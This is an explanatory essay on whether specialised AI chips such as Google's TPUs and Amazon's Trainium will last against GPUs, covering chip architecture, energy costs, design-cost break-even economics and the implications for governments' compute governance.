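# Whether specialised AI training chips will last against general-purpose hardware, and what follows for compute governance

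## Specialised and general-purpose chips, and why regulators count them

A processor is a chip that carries out the instructions of a computer program. Some processors run almost any program at a fair speed, while others run a narrow class of computations very fast and are poor or useless at everything else. AI companies train their models on GPUs (graphics processing units), which can run many kinds of program, and on chips designed for neural networks, such as Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) and Amazon's Trainium. Whether these specialised chips will last is mainly a commercial question, but it is also a political one because governments have begun to steer AI through the hardware it needs. A rule written for one kind of chip may work badly for another.

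### The scale from general to specialised

The central processing unit (CPU), the main processor in a laptop or server, is a general-purpose chip. It carries out instructions largely in sequence and can handle databases, web pages and spreadsheets. The GPU is more specialised. Engineers first built it to draw computer graphics, which means doing the same arithmetic on many pixels at once, so they gave it a large number of cores that work in parallel. Neural networks turned out to need much the same kind of computation, which Hwang calls an "unexpected historical convergence" in *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018).

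Custom AI chips, or application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs), are at the specialised end of the range. Usually one large buyer designs or commissions the chip. Google's explainer *Ask a Techspert* likewise describes CPUs, GPUs and TPUs as "progressively more specialized".

"Specialised" and "general-purpose" are relative terms. A GPU is specialised compared with a CPU but general-purpose compared with a TPU, and writers draw the line where it suits their argument. The 2020 report *AI Chips: What They Are and Why They Matter*, from CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, treated CPUs as general-purpose and counted GPUs as "AI chips", along with AI-specific ASICs and field-programmable gate arrays (chips whose circuits a buyer can reconfigure after manufacture). In the 2026 market, the more active debate is about GPUs and more specialised chips such as TPUs, with GPUs as the general-purpose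 option.

Hwang describes a trade-off between speed and flexibility, in which a specialised chip is faster than a general one at its own task but has fewer uses, is hard to change after deployment, and often costs more than a commodity part. Google Cloud advises customers against using TPUs for programs that branch frequently, work that needs high-precision arithmetic, and neural networks with custom operations in the main training loop. Because of that last limitation, even an AI researcher may be better off with a GPU when testing an unusual idea.

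### What training requires of a chip

A neural network uses a large set of numbers, called parameters, to turn an input into an output. During training, a computer repeatedly runs data through the network, measures the error and adjusts the parameters. Inference means running the trained network, for instance to answer a user's question.

Nearly all the arithmetic in both is matrix multiplication, which combines two grids of numbers through many small multiplications and additions. Each multiplication or addition of numbers with a fractional part is one floating-point operation, or FLOP. Multiplying two grids of *n* rows and *n* columns takes about 2*n*³ operations but involves only 3*n*² numbers, counting the result. With *n* at 1,000, that is two billion operations on three million numbers, or more than 600 operations per number. A designer who knows that a chip will mostly multiply matrices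 can fill it with multipliers and leave out much of the machinery that a CPU needs for unpredictable programs.

Arithmetic is only one of the limits on a chip. JAX's *All About Rooflines* lists two more: how fast the chip can move data, and how much memory it has. Training strains both. Norrie (2021) describes how Google redesigned its first TPU, an inference chip, so that later ones could train. The first TPU loaded its parameters as read-only values, whereas training rewrites them and needs a lot of buffer space for temporary values at every step. The designers therefore rearranged the memory and replaced it with a type that sits inside the chip's package, which raised bandwidth twentyfold. They also connected the memory to a custom network between chips, because a large training computation does not fit on one chip.

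Inference has its own requirements. Hwang's examples are a navigation system in a fast vehicle, where delay is dangerous, and a vision system on a phone, where battery life matters. Response time and energy use matter much less while the same model is being trained in a data centre. The point about energy is now dated. In *Our eighth generation TPUs*, Amin Vahdat, Google's chief technologist for AI infrastructure, calls power a binding constraint in data centres as well.

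### Three questions that are easy to confuse

"Do specialised chips win?" can mean at least three things, and evidence on one is little help with the others. It can mean whether AI chips of any kind beat CPUs at neural networks, whether custom AI chips will last against GPUs, or whether chips made only for training will last against chips that also do inference.

Nobody now trains a leading AI model on CPUs. CSET estimated that AI chips are tens to thousands of times faster and more efficient than CPUs on neural networks, and that a thousandfold lead equals 26 years of CPU progress at the pace of Moore's Law, the historical doubling of the transistors on a chip about every two years. When CPUs were improving quickly and their makers could spread costs over enormous sales, a buyer could often wait for the next CPU instead of buying a specialised chip. But according to Peake's *AI Chip Architectures*,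 the speed of a CPU on a single sequence of instructions grew 52% a year in the 1980s and only 3% a year by 2018, which lengthened the time needed to double performance from about 20 months to 23 years. AI agents have still raised demand for CPUs, because they call on ordinary software as they work. Meta has agreed to deploy tens of millions of cores of Amazon's Graviton CPU for this purpose, according to Schultz's *How Amazon became one of the world's top chip companies*.

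CSET's figures do not apply to the contest between custom chips and GPUs, because they count the GPU among the winners. That contest is still open, with evidence on both sides. Google has run its Gemini models on TPUs for years, and Anthropic's Claude models run on more than a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, according to Schultz, who writes for Amazon and so has a seller's interest. Yet Nvidia, the leading GPU maker, still supplied about three-fifths of the AI computing power that the major chipmakers shipped in the spring of 2026. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's rivals, from AMD to Google* cites the investment strategist Anna Wu, who holds that TPUs cannot replace GPUs across the board and that moving work away from Nvidia is slow and costly. Amazon is hedging between the two. Goldstuck reports in *AWS re:Invent* that the company plans to install another two million Nvidia GPUs over two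 years while it prepares a fourth generation of Trainium.

Companies have only recently begun to seriously test training-only chips, and so far most have moved away from them. Amazon began with two product lines, Inferentia for inference and Trainium for training, as Amazon's *Take a look inside the lab where AWS makes custom chips* explains. By late 2025 customers were also using Trainium heavily for inference, according to Constellation Research's *AWS launches AI factory service, Trainium 3 with Trainium 4 on deck* (2025). Schultz now describes Trainium as built for both training and inference, and says that Bedrock, Amazon's managed AI service, runs most of its inference on it.

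Tesla had designed a supercomputer called Dojo around custom training chips. In August 2025, its chief executive, Elon Musk, confirmed that the company would instead put all its effort into the chips meant for its cars, which he said would be excellent at inference and "at least pretty good for training" (Transport Topics, 2025). He said it made no sense to split Tesla's resources between two quite different designs.

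Google went the other way. In April 2026 it announced one chip for training, TPU 8t, and another for inference, TPU 8i, which revived a split it had tried with two variants of its fifth generation, as Network World's *Google bets on workload-specific TPUs with 8t and 8i launch* (2026) recalls. Gupta and Mugazambi (2026), in *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*, give the specifications:

| | TPU 8t (training) | TPU 8i (inference) |
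|---|---|---|
| Peak speed with 4-bit numbers, in thousand trillion operations per second | 12.6 | 10.1 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 216 GB | 288 GB |
| Bandwidth of that memory | 6,528 GB/s | 8,601 GB/s |
| Memory on the chip itself | 128 MB | 384 MB |

The training chip is about a quarter faster at arithmetic, while the inference chip has a third more memory and reads it about a third faster. The chips differ more in how they are wired together. Google links up to 9,600 training chips in a three-dimensional grid, which suits traffic between neighbours. The inference chips sit in smaller groups with more direct links, which cuts the longest route between two chips in a group of 1,024 from 16 hops to seven. These are differences of degree, and Vahdat says both chips "can run various workloads", so even the best current example of a training chip is not limited to training.

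This drift probably has a technical cause. Every training step includes running the model forward, which is what inference does, so a chip that can train can nearly always do inference too, though perhaps at a higher cost than a chip built for it. A chip built for inference can't necessarily train. Companies are still backing inference-only designs, and OpenAI has developed one called Jalapeño with the chip company Broadcom, according to Hardwareluxx's *Aufbau zum NVIDIA-Konkurrenten*. Judging by these few companies, training-only chips seem the least likely to last.

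### Four possible fates

A specialised chip may last, with buyers choosing it for its narrow job through successive generations. A general-purpose rival may instead improve until the specialised chip's lead no longer justifies a separate part. The makers of the general-purpose chip may also absorb the specialised chip by building its function into their own product, so the separate chip disappears. Or the specialised chip may itself become more general as its designers add flexibility to reach more users.

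AI hardware already shows signs of several of these. JAX's *How to Scale Your Model* observes that early TPUs gave far better performance for their price than contemporary GPUs, but that GPUs with dedicated matrix units are "rapidly changing to fill this niche as well". This absorption has not yet ended the need for TPUs. The guide also describes a risk that does not depend on GPUs improving. If neural networks had failed to catch on, or had changed into something TPUs could not handle, Google's investment would have been wasted.

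The GPU began as a specialised graphics chip and became more general. The TPU has moved a little in the same direction. Norrie describes how its designers replaced fixed-function circuits with a more programmable unit. A chip that has lasted for a decade under one name may therefore have lasted because it became less specialised. To judge whether its survival is evidence for specialisation, we need to compare what it could do at the start with what it can do now.

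### Why governments count chips

Compute is computing power, and compute governance means steering AI development by monitoring, allocating or restricting the hardware it needs. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) makes the fullest case for it. The paper argues that of the inputs to an AI model, which are data, algorithms, compute and skilled people, compute is the one a government could realistically control, because of four properties.

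Large-scale AI training is detectable because it takes thousands of chips in a data centre that draws a great deal of power. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres above 100 megawatts, the size class used to train GPT-4, existed in 2023. Telling AI work apart from other computing is harder, since most data centres host both.

Compute is excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. A user must own the hardware or rent it, and an owner can disconnect a renter. Data and algorithms are harder to restrict because anyone can copy them at almost no cost once they are public. Sastry and colleagues recall that the US government tried and failed in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

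Compute is also quantifiable. An inspector can count chips and look up their speed, memory and bandwidth, while no comparable measure exists for talent. "Compute" can mean either the capacity of the hardware someone holds or the amount of computation that went into a particular model. A regulator may want to know the amount of computation to decide which models deserve scrutiny, and the hardware capacity to check whether a developer could have trained such a model. A US executive order and the EU's AI Act both set thresholds for the amount of computation.

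The supply chain for advanced AI chips is also concentrated. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures the large majority of the most advanced ones, and it relies on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes. Controls on these chips need not affect ordinary electronics. High-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of all high-end chips in 2022, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, where some of the paper's contributors work.

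Sastry and colleagues think a government could use these properties to see who is developing AI, direct capacity towards beneficial projects and enforce rules, for example through an international chip registry or physical limits on the links between chips. They acknowledge that some narrow models may be dangerous yet need little compute, that better algorithms and hardware reduce the compute a given capability requires, and that badly designed monitoring threatens privacy and concentrates power. Compute is also much more useful for governing training than use, since a single copy of a finished model can run on comparatively little hardware.

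Each of the four properties could depend on which chips prevail. Specialised chips could make AI work easier to recognise, since a data centre full of TPUs is almost certainly being used for AI, whereas one full of GPUs may be used for weather forecasting. But a more efficient chip also uses less power for the same training run, which makes the run harder to detect. Excludability has been strongest where custom chips stayed in their makers' own data centres and customers could only rent them. That is changing, as Google now sells complete TPU systems to selected customers for outside data centres, and Amazon plans to sell Trainium directly from late 2027, according to TechSpot's *Amazon will sell its Trainium AI chips directly to customers* (2026). Counting may get harder as custom chips spread, because most makers do not disclose exact sales and Nvidia has disclosed the most, according to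 the *Methodology* of Epoch AI, which produces the main public estimates. The concentration of supply might survive best, because TSMC makes most of Nvidia's processors and also supplies Nvidia's rivals. A shift to custom chips would therefore spread design across more companies but leave manufacturing about as concentrated as it is now.

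## Where a specialised chip's speed advantage comes from

The same factories make GPUs and custom AI chips, so neither kind has better transistors for long. A specialised chip's advantage comes from how its designers use those transistors, and above all from the functions they leave out.

### What generality costs

For each calculation, a general-purpose processor has to fetch an instruction, decode it and find the numbers it refers to before it can do the arithmetic, and then store the result. A modern CPU also predicts which way the program will branch, and reorders instructions to keep its circuits busy. All this work around the arithmetic takes energy and chip area. *Architectures for the AI Era* (Jouppi, 2025) lists this problem first among the insights behind Google's TPU. When a CPU multiplies matrices, most of the energy goes into control circuits and into reading on-chip memory and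 registers (the small stores beside the arithmetic units).

Fetching data from further away takes more energy, because sending a bit means charging a wire, and a longer wire takes more charge. The standard figures, in picojoules (trillionths of a joule), come from a 2014 conference lecture by Horowitz, *Computing's Energy Problem (and what we can do about it)*. *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (Lee and Bruck, 2026) lists his figures for a 45-nanometre manufacturing process alongside later ones for a 7-nanometre process, mostly from Google.

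| Energy in picojoules | 45 nm | 7 nm |
|---|---|---|
| One 32-bit floating-point operation | 3.7 | 1.31 |
| One read from on-chip cache | 10–100 | not given |
| One 64-bit read from ordinary off-chip memory | 1,300–2,600 | about 1,300 |
| The same read from high-bandwidth memory | not given | 250–450 |

On the older process, a read from off-chip memory used at least 350 times as much energy as a calculation. On the newer one it used about 1,000 times as much, because the energy needed for arithmetic had fallen while the energy needed for ordinary memory had not. (Each read brings in two 32-bit numbers, so the gap per number is half as large.) A read from high-bandwidth memory, which sits inside the chip's package, still uses roughly 190 to 340 times as much energy as a calculation. Lee works for the memory maker SK Hynix and the paper argues for putting computation inside memory, so a large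 gap helps its case. But *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) also reports a large gap, with about 0.15 picojoules for a 16-bit operation and 5 picojoules for each bit read from off-chip memory. Reading one 16-bit number therefore takes 80 picojoules, more than 500 times as much as an operation on it.

General-purpose processors fetch data from main memory less often because they keep copies of recently used data in nearby caches. These caches take up chip area that could hold more arithmetic units. *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2018) illustrates this trade-off with an Intel server CPU that could do 28 calculations at once and an Nvidia GPU that could do 3,584, at about a third of the clock speed. The GPU also took at least six times as many clock cycles to reach its nearest cache. This delay severely slows the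 GPU unless it can request data well before it needs them.

A general-purpose processor also has to handle numbers with many digits, which takes large circuits. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) cites figures according to which multiplying two 8-bit integers can take a sixth of the energy and area of a 16-bit floating-point multiplication. For addition, the 8-bit operation can take 1/13 of the energy and 1/38 of the area.

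### Four conditions for specialising

Thompson and Spanuth, drawing on a textbook by Hennessy and Patterson, name four properties of a computation that let a specialised chip do much better than a general one: parallelism, regularity, few memory accesses (locality) and tolerance for low precision. Matrix multiplication in a neural network has all four, though the last two come with qualifications.

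Parallelism is the simplest source of a specialised chip's speed advantage. In matrix multiplication, each number in the result depends on one row of the first matrix and one column of the second, and on no other number in the result. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices therefore gives a million numbers that a chip can compute in any order or all at once.

The sequence of multiplications and additions in a matrix multiplication depends only on the sizes of the matrices, not their values, so a compiler can plan every step before the program runs. The chip then doesn't need to predict branches or reorder instructions, and software can manage the on-chip memory directly instead of relying on a cache.

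Locality depends on the shapes of the matrices being multiplied. Large matrices need hundreds of operations per number, so the chip can do a lot of arithmetic for each read from memory. But when a network processes a single input, the chip multiplies a matrix by a single column of numbers and uses each parameter only once. It then does about two operations per number read, and memory speed limits how fast it can run. Operators avoid this by processing inputs in batches, so that each parameter read serves the whole batch. *Dark Memory and Accelerator-Rich System Optimization in the Dark Silicon Era* (2016) shows that an off-chip read often uses about a hundred times as much energy as a local one. The on-chip memory therefore has to satisfy more than 99% of requests before off-chip reads stop dominating the memory's energy use, and a chip with excellent arithmetic but poor locality would save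 very little energy.

Low precision is suited to neural networks more than to matrix multiplication in general. A physical simulation may also multiply matrices but need many digits. A trained network usually gives nearly the same answer when its parameters are rounded to 8 bits. Training is more sensitive to rounding because it adds up many tiny adjustments, so nearly all training in 2017 used floating-point numbers.

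### A systolic array, step by step

The central part of a TPU is a systolic array, a grid of simple cells that each multiply two numbers, add the product to a running total and pass numbers on to their neighbours. Jouppi recounts that engineers proposed the idea in the 1970s but mainstream chip designers largely forgot it. The design suits matrix multiplication because the chip can fetch a number from memory once and use it in many multiplications.

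The smallest useful case is a 2-by-2 grid that multiplies the inputs (1, 2; 3, 4) by the parameters (5, 6; 7, 8), where semicolons separate rows. The chip first loads one parameter into each cell, with 5 and 6 in the top row and 7 and 8 in the bottom row. The inputs then enter from the left and move one cell to the right at each step. The top row receives 1 and then 3, and the bottom row receives 2 and then 4, starting one step later. Running totals move down, and finished results leave at the bottom.

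| Step | Top left (holds 5) | Top right (holds 6) | Bottom left (holds 7) | Bottom right (holds 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1×5 = 5 | idle | idle | idle |
| 2 | 3×5 = 15 | 1×6 = 6 | 5 + 2×7 = **19** | idle |
| 3 | idle | 3×6 = 18 | 15 + 4×7 = **43** | 6 + 2×8 = **22** |
| 4 | idle | idle | idle | 18 + 4×8 = **50** |

The results in bold make up the answer, (19, 22; 43, 50). The one-step delay in the bottom row brings the 2 into the bottom left cell just as the total of 5 arrives from above.

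The grid performed eight multiplications after reading eight numbers from memory, four parameters and four inputs. A processor that read both numbers from memory for every multiplication would have made 16 reads, and more if it also stored the intermediate totals. The grid therefore halved the reads, and a larger grid saves more. The first TPU had 256 rows and 256 columns, or 65,536 cells, so each input was used in 256 multiplications after a single read. Each cell did one multiplication and one addition per step, and at 700 million steps per second the chip's peak was 92 trillion operations per second. According to Jouppi, the energy overhead per calculation falls more than tenfold.

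The table also shows the design's weakness, which is that half the cell-steps were idle because the grid has to fill up and drain. That loss is negligible only when the stream of inputs is long. Matrices that do not fit the grid also waste cells. One of Google's networks used 600-by-600 matrices, which need nine passes through a 256-by-256 grid, and the last passes in each direction leave most of the cells empty.

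### The first TPU, as Google measured it

Jouppi and colleagues compared three chips that Google ran in the same data centres in 2015: Intel's 18-core Haswell CPU, Nvidia's K80 GPU and the first TPU. They tested only inference, because the first TPU could not train models. Their six neural networks represented 95% of Google's inference demand. Two were plain layered networks, two were LSTMs (networks for sequences such as sentences) and two were convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition. The figures are for one piece of silicon of each type.

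| | Haswell CPU | K80 GPU | First TPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed, trillion operations per second | 2.6 (8-bit), 1.3 (floating point) | 2.8 (floating point) | 92 (8-bit) |
| Memory bandwidth, GB/s | 51 | 160 | 34 |
| Power when busy, watts | 145 | 98 | 40 |
| Average speed, six networks counted equally (CPU = 1) | 1 | 1.1 | 14.5 |
| Average speed, weighted by Google's use (CPU = 1) | 1 | 1.9 | 29.2 |

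The TPU achieved this on a chip at most half the size of the CPU. Control circuits took up just 2% of its area.

Comparing whole servers, the accelerator server's performance per watt was 17 to 34 times that of the CPU server and 14 to 16 times that of the GPU server. Subtracting the power of the ordinary server that hosts the accelerators raises those figures to 41 to 83 and 25 to 29. The paper's headline claim of 30 to 80 times uses this second method.

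The TPU's speed advantage over the GPU varied widely around the average. It was 60 times as fast on one of the plain layered networks and no faster on one of the LSTMs. Memory limited four of the six networks, and on average only 23% of the grid's capacity did useful work. Jouppi and colleagues estimated that fitting the GPU's faster memory would have roughly tripled the TPU's speed. A larger grid of 512 by 512 would have slowed it slightly, because more of the cells would have gone unused. The chip could already do arithmetic faster than its memory could supply data, so specialising further in arithmetic would have gained nothing.

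Some of the lead also came from a limit on response time during inference. The developers of one network wanted 99% of answers within 7 milliseconds, which ruled out large batches on the slower chips. Under that limit, the GPU reached 37% of its best throughput and the TPU reached 80%. Training has no such limit, so this part of the advantage would not carry over.

The comparison also favoured the TPU in some respects. The chip's designers ran the tests, and the GPU worked in floating point while the TPU used 8-bit integers. Google had switched off the GPU's faster clock mode because cooling for it would have meant fewer cards per server. It also excluded a newer Nvidia design that lacked the required protection against memory errors. These choices were reasonable for a data centre buyer, but the result measures the gap between a chip built for neural networks and a GPU designed before neural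 networks were a large market. Nvidia has since added matrix units to its GPUs.

### The accelerator wall

Leaving out unneeded circuits is something a designer can do only once. After that, a specialised chip has to improve by other means, and Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019), in *The Accelerator Wall*, tried to measure how much of its later improvement comes from design at all. ("Accelerator" is the engineers' word for a specialised chip that takes over part of a computer's work.)

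"The Accelerator Wall" uses the data sheets of 1,612 CPUs and 1,001 GPUs to model what a chip should gain from its physical properties alone, meaning its manufacturing process, size, clock speed and power limit. It then divides the actual improvement in a series of chips by the improvement the model predicts, and calls the result the chip specialization return. If a new chip is eight times as fast as an old one, and better transistors account for a factor of four, the return is two.

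Bitcoin mining showed most clearly that dedicated chips improved mainly through better transistors. Mining chips, which repeat one fixed calculation, became 510 times as fast for their area between 2012 and 2016. Better transistors accounted for a factor of 307 and better design for a factor of 1.7. The large gain from specialisation came earlier, in the move from CPUs to dedicated chips. The best mining chips were about 600,000 times as fast for their area as the baseline CPU, but dedicated chips differed among themselves by a factor of only about 600, most of it due to transistors. Video decoders showed the same pattern, with speed rising up to 64-fold while the gain from design stayed flat or fell. In computer games, GPU frame rates improved 13- to 16-fold across the generations studied, with design contributing a factor of only 1.0 to 1.6.

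Neural networks were the exception. On reconfigurable chips running two well-known image-recognition networks, the return on specialisation rose up to sixfold within a few years because researchers were still finding better ways to do the calculation. Fuchs and Wentzlaff expected the return to level off as the field matured. They projected that once transistors stopped improving, which they assumed would happen at 5 nanometres, such chips could speed up only by a further factor of 2.1 to 3.4. In a shorter account for SIGARCH, a society of computer architects, they wrote that "optimization gains are non-recurring." They also pointed out the paradox that the stable, repetitive calculations best suited to a dedicated chip are the ones whose improvements run out soonest.

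The evidence for mature tasks is strong, because three quite different kinds of chip show the same plateau. The forecast for neural networks is much weaker. It is based on four years of data from reconfigurable chips, which include neither TPUs nor training. It also depends on the assumption that transistor progress would end at 5 nanometres, but factories now make chips at 3 nanometres.

### What later TPUs have added

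The usual reply is that designers keep finding new ways to increase speed, especially narrower number formats and larger groups of linked chips. Jouppi counts both among the three main ideas behind the TPU, with the systolic array first.

For the second TPU, Google adopted a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which covers the same range of magnitudes as a 32-bit number but with less precision. The chip multiplies in 16 bits and adds the products in 32. Jouppi reports that this matched the results of Google's existing training software while needing smaller multipliers. The 2026 training chip goes down to 4 bits. Going from 32 bits to 4 took three halvings, and further gains are limited because only two more halvings are possible before a number has a single bit. Each halving also makes it harder to keep the model accurate.

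Linking more chips together has added more speed than making each chip faster. Jouppi's figures for the largest directly linked group in each TPU generation let us roughly separate the two effects. The second-generation group had 256 chips. The third-generation group had four times as many and was ten times as fast, so each chip was about 2.5 times as fast. The fourth-generation group was ten times as fast as the third, at just over a billion billion operations per second, and the v5p group, with 8,960 chips, was more than four times as fast as the fourth. The v5p group was therefore about 400 times as fast as the second-generation group, because it had about 35 times as many chips and each was about 11 times as fast.

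Linking chips helps only if they are not left idle while waiting for data from each other. Jouppi says Google's links are 50 times as fast as Ethernet, the standard data-centre network, at a tenth of the price. Three quarters of workloads kept 99% of their efficiency when spread over about 3,000 fourth-generation chips. That generation also introduced optical switches that can rearrange the connections between chips to suit the job, which Jouppi (2023) describes as the first production use of such switches in a supercomputer. Adding chips to a group lets one training run use more hardware, but the owner still has to pay for that hardware, so each operation is no cheaper. Groups have also nearly stopped growing, as a 2026 group has 9,600 chips, only 7% more than a v5p group.

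Gains per chip have continued, but unevenly. Google Cloud tracks the carbon emitted per operation, counting both manufacture and electricity. On that measure the v5p was only 1.2 times as good as the fourth generation, while its successor Ironwood, measured in January 2026, was 3.7 times as good as the v5p and performed five times as many useful operations. TPUs have clearly not hit a wall. But these figures combine the effects of better transistors with those of everything Google's engineers changed, so they do not show whether Fuchs and Wentzlaff were wrong about design. Jouppi, Yoon and colleagues (2021) also point out in *Ten Lessons From Three Generations Shaped Google's TPUv4i* that semiconductor technology "advances unequally". Logic has improved faster than on-chip memory and wiring, so a design that was well balanced on one process has to change on the next, and some of the design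 skill in each generation goes into keeping the multipliers supplied with data.

A custom chip's survival depends more on its lead over the GPU than on its improvement over its own predecessor. Nvidia has also adopted narrower number formats and linked its chips together, so a TPU needs these techniques to keep pace. They extend its lead only where Google applies them sooner or better.

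## When a specialised chip repays its design cost

A specialised chip can be far faster than a general-purpose one and still lose money for the company that designed it. Before production starts, the company has to pay engineers, license ready-made circuits and buy masks, the patterned plates used to print circuits onto silicon. This design cost is the same for a thousand chips as for a million. The break-even volume is the number of chips that must go into use before their advantages cover the design cost.

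Thompson and Spanuth put the design cost of a specialised chip in 2018 at about $80 million on the newest manufacturing process and $30 million on an older one. Makers of general-purpose chips have such costs too, but they spread them over far more units. A $30 million design cost would add less than eight cents to each of the roughly 400 million processors Intel sold in 2015, but $1,000 to each chip in a run of 30,000.

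### A model of the choice

Thompson and Spanuth compare two ways a user could spend the same money. The user can buy a specialised chip and keep it for *T* years, during which its speed stays the same, or buy a series of general-purpose chips, each better than the last. The user should specialise if the specialised chip delivers at least as much computation over the *T* years.

The specialised chip runs at speed *P*ₛ throughout, so it delivers *P*ₛ × *T*. The general-purpose chips start at speed *P*ᵤ and improve at a continuous rate *r*, so after *t* years their speed is *P*ᵤ × e^(rt). Adding this up over *T* years gives *P*ᵤ × (e^(rT) − 1)/*r*. Dividing both totals by *P*ᵤ × *T* gives the condition for specialising:

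Pₛ/Pᵤ ≥ (e^(rT) − 1)/(rT)

The left side is the speed-up from specialising. The right side is the average speed of the general-purpose chips over the period, as a multiple of their starting speed. The speed-up has to be larger if the user must keep the specialised chip for longer or if general-purpose chips improve faster.

To find *T*, Thompson and Spanuth ask how many general-purpose chips the price of one specialised chip would buy, and multiply by the *m* years for which a user keeps each of them. They assume that both sellers charge the same percentage markup and that both chips cost the same amount, *k*, to manufacture. From Intel's accounts they estimate that fixed costs add about as much again to each general-purpose chip, which brings its cost to 2*k*. A specialised chip costs *k* plus its share of the design cost, *D*/*N*. The markup cancels out, which leaves:

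T = m × (k + D/N)/(2k) = (m/2) × (1 + D/(kN))

| Symbol | Meaning | Value used |
|---|---|---|
| Pₛ/Pᵤ | Speed of the specialised chip divided by the starting speed of the general-purpose chip | 2, 10 or 100 |
| r | ln(1 + yearly improvement of the general-purpose chip in performance per dollar) | 0.392 for 48% a year, 0.077 for 8% |
| m | Years for which a user keeps each general-purpose chip | 4 |
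| D | Design cost of the specialised chip | $30 million |
| k | Cost of manufacturing one chip of either kind | $50 |
| N | Number of specialised chips made | The unknown |
| T | Years for which the user must keep the specialised chip for both options to cost the same | Follows from m, D, k and N |

Suppose a factory makes 167,000 specialised chips. Each costs $230, of which $180 is for design and $50 for manufacturing, while a general-purpose chip costs $100. The same money would buy 2.3 general-purpose chips, which would last 9.2 years if used one after another for four years each. If general-purpose chips get 48% faster each year, their average speed over that period is about ten times their starting speed. To break even, the specialised chip therefore has to be about ten times as fast as a general-purpose chip is at the start.

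The condition has no simple algebraic solution for *N*, so Thompson and Spanuth solved it numerically. The table gives their break-even volumes and the holding time *T* that each implies.

| Speed-up | Volume at 48% a year | T | Volume at 8% a year | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100-fold | 83,000 | 16 years | 15,000 | 84 years |
| 10-fold | 167,000 | 9 years | 27,000 | 47 years |
| 2-fold | 1,000,000 | 3 years | 81,000 | 16 years |

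(The formula actually gives about 84,000 in the last row, slightly more than the published 81,000.)

The two improvement rates come from US Bureau of Labor Statistics data on processors. Performance per dollar rose 48% a year from 2000 to 2004, 29% a year from 2004 to 2008, and 8% a year from 2008 to 2013. Over ten years, growth of 48% a year multiplies performance per dollar by 50, while growth of 8% a year roughly doubles it. In a market of about 83,000 chips, a specialised design could therefore repay its cost in the early 2000s only if it was 100 times as fast as a general-purpose chip, but a decade later it needed to be only twice as fast.

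The number of chips needed to repay the design cost rises in proportion to that cost. If the design costs $80 million instead of $30 million, a chip with a tenfold speed-up must be made in a volume of about 445,000 when general-purpose chips improve by 48% a year. Thompson and Spanuth also leave out the cost of rewriting software for the new chip, and including it would raise the number needed in every case.

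The volumes in the 8% column are too low to take literally, because they assume that chips stay in use for much longer than they typically do. A user would have to keep the same specialised chip for 84 years to justify a production run of 15,000, and even the 81,000 figure assumes 16 years of use. Epoch AI puts the typical life of an AI chip at three to six years. The model does show convincingly that slower progress in general-purpose chips helps specialised ones.

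Speed and volume also explain why some large users never got a chip of their own. Many businesses depend on databases, but transactions arrive unpredictably and are risky to process in parallel, so a dedicated chip would add little speed. Climate modellers' calculations might suit special hardware, but the community is too small to pay for it. Cloud companies can help small users by financing a chip and renting it out to all of them.

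### How departing users weaken the general-purpose chip

In the model, general-purpose chips improve at a fixed rate whatever users decide, but Thompson and Spanuth argue that they improve more slowly as users leave. For decades, sales of general-purpose processors paid for research and new factories, which made the processors better and attracted more users. They think this cycle has reversed. When processors improve slowly, people replace them less often, and users with suitable work move to specialised chips. Manufacturers then find it harder to fund the next improvement from the remaining sales, so it comes later and still more users leave.

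They compare this with the household electric motor. Around 1917, an American company sold a universal home motor for $11.50 that people could attach to various appliances, while a sewing machine with its own motor cost $35. Motors improved more slowly than processors later did, and manufacturers ended up building a different motor into each appliance. If motors had improved as fast as processors, one cheap model might have served for everything from a fan to a blender.

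The evidence on processors is mostly economic. The cost of a leading-edge chip factory rose 11% a year for 25 years, reaching about $7 billion in 2017, while the chip market grew only 5% a year. The number of companies with such factories fell from 25 in 2002–2003 to four by the mid-2010s. Over a decade, Intel's fixed costs rose from 60% of its variable costs to more than 100%. Its chief executive said in 2016 that people were replacing their PCs every five to six years instead of every four.

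These figures show that progress became more expensive and fewer companies could afford it, but not that departing users were a major cause. Thompson and Spanuth themselves say physical limits on shrinking transistors were perhaps the most important cause. Many of the experts they interviewed doubted that going below 7 nanometres would be worth the money, but manufacturers have since gone well below it.

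The cycle has not so far reversed for GPUs. Nvidia's revenue from AI computing hardware rose from $11.3 billion in its 2023 financial year to $102.3 billion two years later, according to Epoch AI, even though Google and Amazon were deploying more of their own chips. Losing users reduces the funds for a general-purpose chip only if the rest of the market grows too slowly to replace them. A company that moves from Nvidia to a custom chip usually still has its chips made by TSMC, so it continues to help pay for the factories Nvidia needs and withdraws money only from Nvidia's design work.

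### Where the model fits AI badly

Thompson and Spanuth model the general-purpose chip as a slowly improving CPU and count the GPU as a specialised chip. But a custom AI chip has to compete with the GPU, which improves much faster than CPUs did after 2008. If GPUs improve by 40% a year, the model gives a break-even volume of about 690,000 for a custom chip that is twice as fast. That is much closer to its result for the early 2000s than to the 81,000 chips needed if GPUs improved slowly.

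Thompson and Spanuth note that when an owner replaces a specialised chip, the new one benefits from the same manufacturing progress as its general-purpose rival. But each generation also needs a new design, and the chips of that generation have to repay the design cost. Judging by Epoch AI's timeline, Google made its v5e TPU for only about a year and a half before switching the production line to the v6e. A long-running family of chips may therefore need to reach its break-even volume again every year or two, although later designs can reuse some of the earlier work.

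Assuming equal markups causes the largest error. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* breaks down the production cost of a leading GPU. Memory costs $2,900, and advanced packaging, which joins the memory and processors in one module, costs $1,100. The processor silicon makes up less than 15% of the total. Epoch AI derived these figures from public reports and analysts' estimates, and gives a plausible range of $5,700 to $7,300 for the whole module.

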